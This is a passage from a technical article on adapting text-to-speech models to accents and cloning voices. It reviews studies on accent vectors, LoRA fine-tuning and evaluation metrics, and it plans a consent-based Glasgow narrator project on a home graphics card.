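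|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 8.9 | 3.92 | 23.3% | 56.7% | 5.5% | 78% | 3.91 |
| Hindi | 27.2 | 2.57 | 2.2% | 24.2% | 10.4% | 78% | 3.15 |
| Spanish | 52.2 | 2.79 | 15.5% | 39.7% | 17.3% | 54% | 3.28 |
| Mandarin | 125.5 | 2.57 | 27.4% | 33.8% | 34.4% | 71% | 2.31 |
| French | 337.6 | 2.63 | 12.2% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 66% | 3.00 |
| German | 375.1 | 2.93 | 14.3% | 27.4% | 11.0% | 54% | 3.04 |

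The British accent had the least speech and the best results in nearly every column, but this does not mean that extra hours are useless. The British recordings were much cleaner, and British English is far closer than Mandarin to what XTTS-v2 already produced with the English token. Every accent also got the same 60,000 training steps, so the German set gave the model more variety but no more training. If the clips were of similar length, the model went through each British clip roughly 40 times as often as each German one.

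The experiment also does not show that a British accent needs nine hours of speech, because Lertpetchpun and colleagues did not repeat the training with two hours or thirty minutes. The Scottish result at Johns Hopkins suggests that less may be enough when the model is also learning other accents.

Mandarin gave the worst results. The classifier's probability rose by only 6.4 percentage points, and Whisper got about one word in three wrong. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute this to the recording quality and the differences between the languages, since Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words and allows fewer kinds of syllable. The Hindi recordings had the same quality score but gave a word error rate of 10.4%, so the language itself probably matters more than the recording quality.

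The classifier and the listeners also ranked Spanish and Hindi differently. Spanish scored 39.7% and Hindi 24.2% with the classifier, but Spanish scored 54% and Hindi 78% with the listeners. This is partly because the classifier has a single category for speakers of all Romance languages, so a Spanish accent that sounds French still counts as a success. The listeners had to tell Spanish, French and German accents apart, and these were the ones they confused most.

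### What 56.7% means

The classifier, developed at the same university, comes from *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It sorts English speech into 16 accent groups and was right for 75.8% of the paper's test recordings. The paper treats a probability of 50% as high confidence, so an average of 56.7% is a good score.

Another synthetic voice has scored higher. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues combined a preset British voice in Kokoro with their British pronunciation rules, the same kind of classifier scored the result at about 80%. Someone who needs any British voice, rather than a particular person's, may therefore get a stronger accent from Kokoro without any training.

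*Accent Vector* does not give classifier scores for the real VCTK speakers, which would be the best comparison. A simpler version of the classifier, with three broad categories, gave a few real VCTK recordings from England, Scotland and Ireland an average "British Isles" score of only 55.1%. A synthetic voice that scores 56.7% could therefore be closer to a real one than it appears, although scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

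### The adapter or the reference clip

The 78% recognition rate for the British accent is the most encouraging result for someone like the forum user with the British teacher. But the listeners never heard the original XTTS-v2 with a British reference clip. They might have recognised some of the original model's speech as British too, so it is unclear how much of the 78% is due to the adapter.

In the group's test with Kokoro, 14 listeners named the accent correctly 79% of the time when a Hindi voice read English with no changes to the pronunciation. With a Spanish voice they did so only 7% of the time, and most thought the accent was American. Pronunciation rules raised the Spanish figure to 76%. So even within one model, the voice alone can convey one accent well and another hardly at all.

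The classifier results are better evidence for the adapter, because both the 23.3% and the 56.7% come from speech generated with British reference clips. They show that the adapter strengthens an accent already in the clip, but not that it can give an American voice a British accent.

The results for mixed accents offer some evidence that the adapter can give a British accent to a voice that lacks one. The reference clips were apparently in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, and the model used the British adapter at half strength along with another adapter. The probability of a British accent rose from 9.3% to 20.5% with the Spanish clips, from 4.3% to 17.8% with the Mandarin clips, and from 3.4% to 9.6% with the Hindi clips, but these scores are still low.

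In a more direct test, Feng, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the cloning model F5-TTS on eight Chinese dialects, with ten hours of recordings for each, and then gave it reference clips in standard Mandarin (*Task Vector in TTS*, 2025). Listeners who knew the dialects gave ordinary fine-tuning an average of 1.85 out of 5 for dialect and sound quality combined. Raising α to 3, well beyond the fine-tuned model, increased the score to 3.18, compared with 3.69 for real recordings. Speaker similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so some of the speaker's timbre was lost as the dialect became stronger. A version with LoRA adapters scored only 2.35.

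*Accent Vector* reports no results for values of α above 1. Testing them would take little compute, and the Chinese result suggests they could help when the clip has the wrong accent. With LoRA, α should multiply only one of the adapter's two matrices, because doubling both makes the correction four times as large.

The listener test has other weaknesses. The percentages all match fractions of 65, so 78% probably means 51 correct answers out of 65. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way even if every answer were independent. All 16 listeners lived in the United States, and some were not native speakers. Five of the seven options were second-language accents and one was American, so a listener could pick "British" for any voice that sounded native but not American. Listeners did not have to distinguish British from Australian, or notice a northern vowel in a southern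 sentence, as the teacher's pupils in England might well do.

### Mixing two accents

Someone who grew up in Madrid and then spent twenty years in London may have traces of both accents. To imitate this, Lertpetchpun and colleagues added two accent vectors, each with its own strength:

θ_mixed = θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂

If the British vector would raise the parameter from its original 0.30 by 0.04 and the Spanish vector would lower it by 0.02, using both at half strength gives 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.31. The vectors partly cancel here, but they may change other parameters in the same direction.

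Mixing the Spanish and Hindi adapters at half strength raised the classifier's probability for both accents, from 14.6% to 24.3% for Spanish and from 1.1% to 10.9% for Hindi. Mixing Spanish and British raised the British probability but lowered the Spanish one from 14.6% to 5.6%, below its level with no adapter. Mixing Mandarin and British lowered the Mandarin probability in the same way.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect the classifier is responsible, because it was trained mostly on North American and English speech and may detect a British accent more readily. Its probabilities must also add up to 100%, so a gain for one accent lowers the total for the others. This constraint cannot be the only cause, because a separate similarity score without it also fell, from 0.41 to 0.31 for Spanish. The British vector may have actually removed some of the Spanish accent. Listeners heard no mixed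 accents, so their judgments cannot help settle this.

Users can at least adjust the balance between the accents, raising the Spanish share if they find that accent too faint. When the researchers gave Spanish a strength of α and British a strength of 1 − α, changing α shifted the classifier's output from one accent towards the other.

### Stronger accents and more recognition errors

As α rose, Whisper's word error rate also rose for both the British and the Hindi accent, while the predicted naturalness slowly fell. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute part of this to Whisper's difficulty with accents, as they did in their Kokoro test.

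Results on real speech partly support this explanation. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports an error rate of 13.2% for the same size of Whisper on 511 real recordings of Indian-accented English. The synthetic Hindi accent's 10.4% is lower, but the real recordings came from Common Voice and were probably noisier. A larger version of Whisper had a higher error rate on those recordings, 19.0%, mostly because it got stuck repeating words. Some errors in such tests are therefore clearly unrelated to how intelligible the speaker is.

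The Chinese experiment had a similar result. When Feng and colleagues raised α to 3, the error rate rose from 9.0% to 15.4%, but even genuine dialect recordings had an error rate of 16.6%. Much of the increase may be because the speech had become more like the dialect.

The Mandarin accent's 34.4% error rate is harder to excuse. Listeners gave those samples 2.31 for naturalness, by far the lowest score, which suggests that the speech itself was faulty. The published error rates may be too low, because Lertpetchpun and colleagues discarded samples where Whisper's transcript had more than six words a second. This removes cases where Whisper added words that weren't spoken, but garbled speech may have caused some of those errors. The listener test did not ask people to write down what they heard, which would have separated a strong accent from unclear speech.

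A British accent seems to add few errors, with an error rate of 5.5% at full strength. For a second-language accent, a lower α may be better when the listener has to follow every word.

The same trade-off appears in a newer model. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (November 2026) describes 14 accent adapters trained on native speech presented as English, following the *Accent Vector* method. At α = 1, the adapters raised the average rate of the intended accent from 12.6% to 39.3%, but also raised the word error rate from 3.7% to 14.3%.

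The arithmetic does not always work. Feng and colleagues found that it damaged CosyVoice's speech quality. In *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech*, Brito and Candido Junior (2026) used it to try to make the open-weight model Qwen3-TTS sound angry, with about half an hour of speech from one person. Full fine-tuning produced either noise or the original calm voice, and some of the LoRA adapters made the model laugh. Accent may be easier to capture than anger, and half an hour from a single speaker is very little, so an accent adapter for Qwen3-TTS could still succeed with more varied recordings.

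## When more recordings of one speaker make the voice worse

A home project may well have only one speaker, but recording that person for as long as possible may not produce the best voice. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) fine-tuned the same model separately on six audiobook readers and rated the output with DNSMOS, a program that predicts opinion scores. After fine-tuning, scores rose for all three readers with about four hours of recordings. Of the three with 14 to 18 hours, two scored lower and one stayed the same.

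The model, Neuphonic's *NeuTTS Air*, combines a half-billion-parameter Qwen language model with a codec. Like the transformer in XTTS, the language model predicts audio codes, and the codec turns them into sound. Purwar and Choudhary trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the language model alone, using an Nvidia L4 card with 24 GB of memory. They trained on each reader's clips five times, updating the adapter after every eight clips. Then they generated one 180-character sentence five times per reader and averaged the scores.

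| Reader | Hours | Average clip (seconds) | Energy spread (dB) | Score before | Score after 1,000 steps | Change | Score after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 3.832 | 3.861 | +0.03 | 3.813 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 3.717 | 4.141 | +0.42 | 4.106 |
| 11614 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.680 | 3.818 | +0.14 | 3.768 |
| 1401 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 3.659 | 3.385 | −0.27 | 3.435 |
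| 1212 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 3.647 | 3.233 | −0.41 | 3.350 |
| 1259 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 3.665 | 3.664 | 0.00 | 3.614 |

Speaker similarity rose for all six readers, by 0.005 to 0.11. With the adapters, even the generated speech for readers 1401 and 1212 was closer to their real voices, although its predicted quality fell.

### Variety, hours or clip length

Purwar and Choudhary think the second group's recordings were too uniform. If a reader always sits in the same room at the same distance from the same microphone, the adapter can learn the hiss and echo along with the voice. They measure variety by the energy spread, which is the standard deviation of the sound's energy. They conclude that a spread above 13 dB reliably leads to improvement and one below 10 dB risks a collapse in quality.

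The figures fit this only partly. Reader 1259 had the smallest spread and did not get worse. Across the six readers, energy spread has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the change in score, but hours of recordings have one of −0.77, so they predict the outcome equally well. The spread of DNSMOS scores among the training clips has a higher correlation, 0.94, but this may partly reflect clip length, since a three-second clip holds only a few words and its score probably varies more. With six readers in two groups, almost anything that separates the groups will correlate with the result.

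Energy spread is also a doubtful measure of variety. A spread of 13 dB seems too large to come only from differences between one reader's clips, so it probably includes the difference between speech and pauses. Pauses are quieter in a clean recording, which makes the spread larger. The two readers with the smallest spreads, 1259 and 1212, also had the noisiest reference clips.

The two groups came from different collections of LibriVox audiobooks. The first collection, described in *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset* (2021), accepted only recordings with speech at least 32 dB above the noise. The long clips came from *Libriheavy HQ*, which includes a 28-second recording of reader 1212 reading a single Henry James sentence. The first group may simply have had cleaner recordings, although the training clips of both groups had similar DNSMOS scores.

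Clip length could also matter. *FreyaTTS* (2026) describes a Turkish model fine-tuned on one speaker with no clips of one or two words. The model broke down on isolated words and numbers, sometimes repeating them in a loop, until the developers added short clips of the same speaker. But if models simply did best on text about as long as their training clips, the NeuTTS experiment should have had the opposite result, because a 180-character sentence is closer in length to the second group's clips, which average about 42 words, than to the first group's, which average seven.

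The experiment doesn't show that extra hours do harm, because Purwar and Choudhary never compared four and 18 hours of recordings from the same reader. The readers with fewer hours also had more clips. Purwar and Choudhary used the first 5,000 clips from each of them, while the other readers had roughly 3,300 to 4,400.

Two adapters, each trained on all three short-clip readers together, come closest to testing the effect of recording hours. The average score was 3.88 with two hours per reader and 3.82 with one, and speaker similarity was 0.738 and 0.735 respectively. This suggests that the second hour added little, but not that it made the voices worse. A better test would take one reader with 18 hours of recordings, train on different amounts, and cut the same recordings into both short and long clips.

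The adapter trained on two hours per reader also scored 3.81 on the three long-clip readers, who were not in its training data. Their own adapters averaged 3.51. Purwar and Choudhary present this as successful generalisation, but speaker similarity was only 0.43, below the untuned model's 0.47. Some of the higher score may come from replacing a noisy voice with a cleaner one that resembles the reader less.

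### Weak evidence that the voices got worse

No listeners took part in the experiment. Purwar and Choudhary chose DNSMOS because it gave consistent scores and did not favour short clips, but consistent scores can still differ from listeners' ratings. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) compared DNSMOS scores with listeners' ratings of 20 speech models and found a rank correlation of only 0.41 for clean audiobook speech.

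*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such programs give the higher score to the clip that listeners prefer. DNSMOS did so for 68% of pairs in a collection with many audible faults, but for only 52% of pairs from four clean commercial systems, where guessing would give 50%. The programs are much better at detecting noise, and they ranked a clean clip above a copy with added noise at least 98% of the time. DNSMOS could therefore have detected real noise in reader 1212's synthetic voice, but it is a poor guide to small differences between clean voices.

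There is some separate evidence of noise for this reader. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for cleaner sound, fell from 20.4 to 12.4 dB after fine-tuning. For reader 1401, it rose from 32.2 to 40.8 dB. If the higher ratio and the lower DNSMOS score come from the same adapter, noise cannot explain the lower score.

The scores also depend heavily on the reference clip. When Purwar and Choudhary gave reader 1's adapter a nine-second clip instead of a six-second one, the score rose from 3.76 to 4.10. That increase of 0.34 is larger than most of the changes they attribute to fine-tuning.

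More seriously, the paper contains a second set of scores with the same starting values, in which all six readers' scores improve. Reader 1212 gains 0.07 instead of losing 0.41, and reader 1401 gains 0.09 instead of losing 0.27. Purwar and Choudhary do not explain the difference. These two readers still gain the least, so their recordings may have been less useful, but it is uncertain whether fine-tuning made either voice worse.

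Even if it did, part of the damage is reversible. The model picks each audio code at random, using the probabilities it has computed, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Purwar and Choudhary lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 and limited the choice to the 40 most likely codes instead of 50. Reader 1212's score rose from 3.23 to 3.46, while the scores of the three short-clip readers fell by about 0.1. It makes sense to try these settings before discarding an adapter.

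### Lower loss with worse sound

Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the audio codes in real recordings. If the probability of a correct code rises from 10% to 20%, its negative logarithm falls from 2.30 to 1.61.

The codes represent everything in the recording, including the hiss. During a pause in a noisy recording, the correct codes represent hiss, so a model that predicts clean silence gets a higher loss than one that predicts hiss. People often check for memorisation by computing a validation loss on clips kept out of the training set. But if those clips come from the same reader and microphone, they contain the same hiss, so the validation loss also falls as the model learns to predict it.

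A second cause is that the model receives the true earlier codes during training but has to continue from its own when it generates speech. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) describes this usual training practice and warns that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better sound. One bad choice can lead the model into a sequence unlike anything in the training recordings, and the loss doesn't measure how well it recovers.

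Purwar and Choudhary found that the loss fell smoothly for every reader, while the DNSMOS scores moved up and down. The scores for readers 1401 and 1212 fell the most in the first 1,000 steps and then recovered slightly. The researchers suggest that the frozen original model gradually regained influence. This is hard to accept, since the original parameters don't change and nothing in the described training pulls the adapter back towards them. The recovery was only 0.05 for reader 1401 and 0.12 for reader 1212, so it may be chance.

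The loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. A clear rise in validation loss is still a useful warning of memorisation, but a fall does not mean the voice is improving. A user can save a copy of the adapter every few hundred steps, generate the same new sentences with each copy and with the original model, and compare the results blind. The sentences should include single words as well as long passages, given what happened with *FreyaTTS*.

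### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Purwar and Choudhary also fine-tuned the whole language model for readers 1 and 2. Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA for reader 1 (4.08 versus 3.86) but lower for reader 2 (4.01 versus 4.14). Both methods scored higher than the original model.

The comparison was uneven. Full fine-tuning takes more memory, so the researchers adjusted the model after every two clips instead of every eight. That meant four times as many adjustments, each based on less data. The researchers also don't report speaker similarity for the fully fine-tuned versions. LoRA seems the better starting point because its loss fell more steadily, but the scores don't show that it gives a better voice.

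### Cloning with seconds or minutes of speech

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gain in speaker similarity from much less speech. Alania-2 is a Turkish text-to-speech model with 488 million parameters. The authors' company, PatientDesk AI, sells it as an online service and has not released the weights. Customers can make an "instant clone", which uses zero-shot cloning, or a "professional clone", which uses a LoRA adapter trained on one to five minutes of one person's speech.

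Saygili and colleagues tested instant clones made from reference clips of 5 to 120 seconds from four speakers. Speaker similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds to 0.64–0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds the speech broke down, and Whisper got 47% of the characters wrong when transcribing it. Choosing the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording rather than the first 20 raised similarity from 0.637 to 0.672. Background noise only 12 dB below the speech made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words.

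How the model uses the clip also matters. At first, the service gave the model the clip with its transcript and had it continue the recording, and the output skipped 21.9% of the words. Supplying only the audio and automatically checking the output reduced this to 1.7%. Purwar and Choudhary found no consistent effect of clip length with NeuTTS, which they attribute to having joined short clips and cut up long ones. They recommend a single continuous recording.

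A professional clone uses a rank-32 adapter. The program splits the recordings into utterances of 3 to 15 seconds and trains for 200 steps on 80 seconds of speech, or up to 400 steps on five minutes. This took 84 to 126 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. Across four speakers, average similarity rose from 0.65 with instant clones to 0.77 with professional ones, but character errors also rose, from 1.9% to 2.6%.

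The service decides whether to use an adapter based on the speech it produces rather than its loss. The speech's similarity to recordings kept out of training must be at least 0.02 higher than the instant clone's. Its character error rate must stay below 5%, or below 1.5 times the instant clone's rate if that is higher. An adapter could therefore raise the error rate from 1.9% to 4.9% and still pass.

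An adapter trained on 580 seconds of one speaker's speech scored 0.68 for similarity, while an adapter trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Saygili and colleagues suggest that matching the recording session matters more than the amount of audio. But they warn against reading much into similarity differences below about 0.05, and this one is 0.04. Most of their results come from single runs, and they did not hold a listening test with many listeners.

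For a professional clone, the service requires the owner of the voice to read a random sentence aloud in the browser. A program checks the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, it rejected 0.5% of genuine matches and accepted 0.45% of comparisons between different people. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed.

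### Whether the accent survived

Neither study measured whether the speaker's accent survived, and higher speaker similarity doesn't prove that it did. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between speaker similarity and listeners' accent ratings was 0.90 for system averages but only 0.34 for individual clips.

Their results also suggest a limit on what fine-tuning NeuTTS can achieve. Listeners rated the untuned NeuTTS Air at 3.56 out of 5 for accent, compared with 4.68 for real recordings. When the researchers passed real recordings through its codec without the language model, the rating was 4.21. An adapter on the language model might close much of the gap between 3.56 and 4.21, but it probably cannot restore what the codec removes.

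Automatic measures are unlikely to replace local listeners for judging accent. Zhong and colleagues had 47 listeners from Scotland and Australia mark the parts of words where a clone's accent differed from the original, and the best of seven automatic measures had a correlation of only 0.22 with those marks. Someone fine-tuning on a single speaker could ask people from the speaker's region to mark sentences from each saved copy of the adapter in the same way, because the copy that sounds cleanest may not have the most accurate accent.

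## Planning an accent project on one home computer

Suppose a volunteer at a Glasgow history society wants a synthetic narrator with a local accent for the society's audio guides. The volunteer has a home computer with a 24 GB graphics card, such as an Nvidia RTX 3090. Twelve adults who grew up in Glasgow have agreed to record speech for this purpose, and one of them will also provide the narrator's voice. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from other accents, so the amounts of speech and the training times are only starting points.

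### Trying current models without training

Cloning the narrator's voice from a short clip takes minutes, so it makes sense to try this before recording hours of speech. Three recent open-weight models can do this on the volunteer's graphics card. Qwen (2026), an AI team at Alibaba, released Qwen3-TTS in January after training it on more than five million hours of speech. VoxCPM2 followed in April, and its project page (*VoxCPM2*, 2026) has scripts for LoRA and full fine-tuning. ZONOS3-Mini is the newest, and its model card (Zyphra, *ZONOS3-Mini*) lists 43 languages.

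| Model | Parameters | Languages | Licence | Fine-tuning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | 10 | Apache 2.0 | Base models and training code | 2.5 GB of weights for the smaller size |
| VoxCPM2 | 2 billion | 30 | Apache 2.0 | LoRA and full | About 8 GB to run |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 0.9 billion | 43 | Apache 2.0 | Training code | About 1 GB in 8-bit form |
| Fish Audio Drama 3 | 35 billion | 83 | Free commercial use only below $500,000 annual revenue | Impractical on this card | 37 GB to run |

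The Fish Audio figures come from *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026). An unofficial compressed version needs 20.8 GB for its weights, which would leave almost no room for anything else. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, so the society could sell its guides, but the licence covers only the model and grants no rights to another person's voice. Licences can also differ between sizes of the same model. According to Gradium's *Phonon update*, the 31-million-parameter version of its small speech model Phonon has an Apache licence, but the 40-million-parameter version has a non-commercial one.

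Benchmarks don't help much in choosing between the models. In a comparison on the VoxCPM2 page, Qwen3-TTS has the lower English word error rate (1.23% against 1.84%) and VoxCPM2 the higher speaker similarity (0.753 against 0.717), but neither score measures accent. *RVCBench* (2026) tests cloning models on 12 English accents, and one model's Scottish clones had a word error rate of only about 1%, but a clone could score that well even if it spoke with an American accent.

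The best direct evidence is the test by Zhong and colleagues in which Scottish listeners rated clones from MaskGCT and F5-TTS at only 2.0 to 2.5 out of 5 for accent. The same listeners gave SPARC, which rebuilds a real recording instead of reading out text, 3.9 for the female speaker and 3.6 for the male one, so they were evidently willing to score higher when more of the accent survived. Both cloning models date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, although *Singlish, Can or Not?* reports that the more recent Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 also copied the timbre of Singaporean speakers while flattening their accent towards generic English.

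The volunteer can find out in an evening. The narrator records a clip of about ten seconds, and each model uses it to read the same 20 sentences. More than one way of supplying the clip is worth trying. Qwen3-TTS can either reduce it to a speaker embedding or use the recording with its transcript, and Qwen reports that the transcript method preserves rhythm and melody better. ZONOS3-Mini accepts either an embedding or the clip's audio codes. In the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, embeddings gave much higher speaker similarity (81.2 against 69.8 out of 100), but the codes carry rhythm and melody as well as the voice. Rhythm and melody are part of an accent, so the codes could still produce speech that sounds more Glaswegian, despite their lower similarity score.

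If a few people from Glasgow think one of the clones sounds local, the project needs no training. If the clones come close, briefly adjusting the model to a single clip may help. *VoiceTTA* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added four small trainable inputs to F5-TTS and adjusted them for 50 steps, using a few seconds of speech. At each step the model produced four versions of a sentence, and the program favoured those that best matched the clip's voice and its variation in pitch and loudness, and that Whisper could still transcribe accurately. For accented clips, listeners' ratings of similarity in style rose from 3.22 to 3.46, but naturalness fell from 3.62 to 3.51. None of the criteria measured pronunciation, so this method is unlikely to turn an American vowel into a Scottish one.

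### How much speech to record

A model that only has to speak in the narrator's own voice needs the least training data. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues, 2026) took a model trained only on American English and fine-tuned its decoder on ten sentences from one speaker, about 36 seconds of speech. Similarity to real Indian-accented speech, computed from accent embeddings, rose from 0.27 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 for real recordings. For Korean-accented English, it rose from 0.32 to 0.61, compared with 0.72. A single Indian English sentence was enough to reach 0.67, and the score barely changed after three.

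Other qualities got worse. For the Indian accent, UTMOS's predicted naturalness score fell from 3.8 to 2.7, and Whisper's word error rate rose from 6.4% to 11.7%. The similarity score may also partly reflect how closely the model copies the speaker's voice, since accent embeddings often contain information about the speaker. So 36 seconds can move a model towards an accent, but visitors probably wouldn't want to listen to the result for a whole tour.

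More practical amounts of audio are still small. VoxCPM2's developers suggest 5 to 10 minutes can be enough to adapt it to a speaker, though they give no accent results. *TTS doesn't suck anymore* (2026), a hobbyist's blog post, describes fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-TTS on 30 minutes of the hobbyist's own reading, cut into 200 samples. The hobbyist thought it sounded cleaner than an earlier Chatterbox clone, though perhaps a little less like the real voice. Purwar and Choudhary found little benefit from a second hour per reader, so an hour from the narrator is plenty for a first attempt.

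Training an accent that works with any voice requires recordings from more people. The Singapore experiment had 56.8 hours of speech from 50 speakers and used 60% of it (about 34 hours) for training. The researchers measured how similar the accent in each synthetic sentence was to a real recording of the same sentence. For Chatterbox, similarity rose by 0.126 for the 50 training speakers and by 0.092 for 42 speakers who were not in the training data, so almost three-quarters of the gain carried over to new voices. For CosyVoice 3, it rose by only about 0.03 in both groups. No listeners rated the speech, and nobody repeated the training with fewer speakers, so we don't know whether fewer than 50 would be enough.

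*Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (Yeo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares CosyVoice2 models fine-tuned on 10, 50 and 100 hours of conversations from Singapore and Malaysia in which people switch between Mandarin and English. The opinion score predicted by UTMOS rose only from 2.9 with 10 hours to 3.1 with 50 and 3.2 with 100, compared with 3.6 for real recordings. The researchers also trained Whisper on each model's synthetic speech and tested it on real conversations. Its error rate fell from 21.8% with the 10-hour model to 15.2% with the 50-hour model and 13.8% with the 100-hour model, compared with 13.4% after training on real recordings.

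This does not show that an accent project needs 50 hours of recordings. Yeo and colleagues, like Halychanskyi and colleagues, wanted better speech recognition, and a recogniser can improve even if the accent in its training speech is inaccurate. Halychanskyi and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing some speech sounds at random, at the same rate as their deliberate accent changes. Whisper got 47% of the words wrong in the resulting "Indian" speech, yet recognisers trained on it improved almost as much as those trained on the deliberate changes. The extra hours in the CosyVoice2 experiment may also have taught the model to imitate casual conversation, which an audio guide does not need.

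The Johns Hopkins work included 1.5 hours of Scottish-accented speech in a much larger training set, and the British accent vector used 8.9 hours of speech. Five to ten hours of speech from at least ten people therefore seems a reasonable first target for an accent that can be applied to other voices.

A dialect or language that the model barely knows is much harder to add. If the society wanted guides in broad Scots, with words such as "didnae" and "wean" (child), the model would have to learn new words and spellings as well as new sounds. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DiaMoE-TTS* with Chinese dialects, many of which have less than ten hours of good recordings. They trained F5-TTS further on about 700 hours of Mandarin and 400 hours of dialect speech. They then added the Nanjing dialect using about three hours of recordings, and two styles of Peking opera recitation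 using about three hours for both styles combined.

The new varieties were hard to understand. A speech recogniser had an error rate of 32% on the Nanjing speech and 40% and 69% on the two opera styles. Listeners rated the Nanjing speech 1.75 out of 5 and the opera styles 3.04 and 2.84. Recognisers often make mistakes with dialects, but that cannot explain all the errors, because for Xi'an, a dialect in the main training set, the error rate was 33% for the researchers' model and 0.3% for a commercial one.

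Phonetic symbols made the biggest difference. Chen and colleagues found error rates above 90% in all four dialects they tested when they used pinyin, the standard Roman spelling of Mandarin, and between 30% and 49% when they used phonetic symbols. A project in broad Scots would probably also need phonetic transcriptions, and many more hours of speech than volunteers can easily record.

The society's guides are in standard English, so the volunteer needs only the accent. A workable plan is to record one hour from the narrator and half an hour from each of nine other speakers, for a total of 5.5 hours. The last two people record about ten minutes each, which the volunteer keeps out of the training set. The volunteer can then train one adapter on the narrator alone and another on all ten speakers, and have listeners judge whether the extra speakers helped. Recording the narrator first is sensible,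 because an adapter trained on that hour may be good enough.

### Scripts, recordings and transcripts

The script should contain many words that sound different in Glasgow and American accents. Most Scottish speakers use the same vowel in "pull" and "pool" and pronounce the r in "car", and many Glaswegians replace the t in "water" with a catch in the throat. Each of these features should appear in dozens of sentences and in different positions, because an r before a vowel can sound different from one at the end of a sentence. An audio guide also needs dates, numbers and place names. A model can't predict from the spelling that the nearby town of Milngavie is pronounced roughly "mull-guy".

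Half an hour of speech makes about 300 six-second clips. The speakers should read mostly different sentences, so that the recordings cover more words. People often shift towards a more formal accent when they read aloud, so each speaker could spend the last few minutes describing the street they grew up in. The volunteer will have to transcribe that part by hand.

Zhong and colleagues had their speakers read two passages that phoneticians use to compare varieties of English, *Comma Gets a Cure* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They took the reference clips from the second and the test sentences from the first, so listeners could compare each synthetic sentence with a real recording of the same words. The volunteer can do the same with the narrator and the two test speakers, as long as neither passage is in the training set.

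A quiet room matters more than an expensive microphone, because the adapter can also learn background noise. Recording at 48 kHz is safest because software can convert the clips to a lower rate later. VoxCPM2 produces sound at 48 kHz, while Orpheus, another open-weight model, needs training clips at 24 kHz. Most clips should be 3 to 15 seconds long. The set should also include some single words and numbers to avoid the breakdowns that the FreyaTTS paper reports.

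Unsloth's *Text-to-Speech (TTS) Fine-tuning Guide* describes a simple format consisting of a folder of audio files and a table with each file's path and transcript. Adding a third column for the speaker lets the volunteer keep all of a person's recordings out of the training set, and makes it easy to train a new adapter without the recordings of someone who withdraws consent.

Each transcript should contain the words the speaker said, in ordinary spelling. If the script has "cannot" and the speaker says "cannae", the volunteer should change the transcript or record the sentence again. Otherwise the model may learn to replace words in the guide. "Water" keeps its usual spelling however the speaker pronounces the t, because the adapter is supposed to learn that pronunciation.

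A speech recogniser can help the volunteer find mistakes, but the volunteer shouldn't use it to delete clips automatically. The Singapore researchers used a version of Whisper adapted to Singlish and discarded clips where more than half the words differed from the transcript, after checking some by hand and finding that the transcripts often didn't match the audio. This left 85.7% of the recordings. Standard Whisper makes more errors on some Scottish accents, so automatic deletion could remove the strongest Glasgow speech. The volunteer has about 3,300 clips, and can instead listen to the few hundred where Whisper's output differs most from the transcript.

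### What fits in 24 GB

Full fine-tuning with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its correction, four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold Adam's two running averages. For the larger Qwen3-TTS this makes

1.7 billion × 16 bytes = 27.2 GB

which is already more than the card has. The program also needs room for activations, the intermediate results it keeps while working out the corrections. VoxCPM2 would need 32 GB before activations.

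With LoRA, the original parameters stay fixed and need only two bytes each:

1.7 billion × 2 bytes = 3.4 GB

An adapter with 20 million parameters adds 20 million × 16 bytes, or about 0.3 GB. That leaves about 20 GB for activations and the computer's display. By the same calculation, VoxCPM2's fixed parameters take 4 GB, so either model should fit comfortably.

Full fine-tuning is possible with the smaller models. ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million parameters, so it needs about 14 GB of memory. It uses only about 100 million of them for each step of speech. This reduces computing time but not memory use, because any of the parameters may be needed at the next step. Bartlett notes that the model card for the "0.6B" Qwen3-TTS gives its size as 0.9 billion parameters, which raises the estimate from 9.6 to 14.4 GB. The 27.2 GB estimate for the larger version may also be too low.

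Activations take up more memory when the clips are longer or the program processes more of them at once. If the card runs out of memory, the program can process one clip at a time and add up the corrections from eight clips before adjusting the parameters. This takes longer but has nearly the same effect as processing all eight together. The volunteer can also convert the recordings to audio codes in advance, as the Singapore researchers did for Chatterbox, so that the codec does not take up memory during training.

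### Training settings

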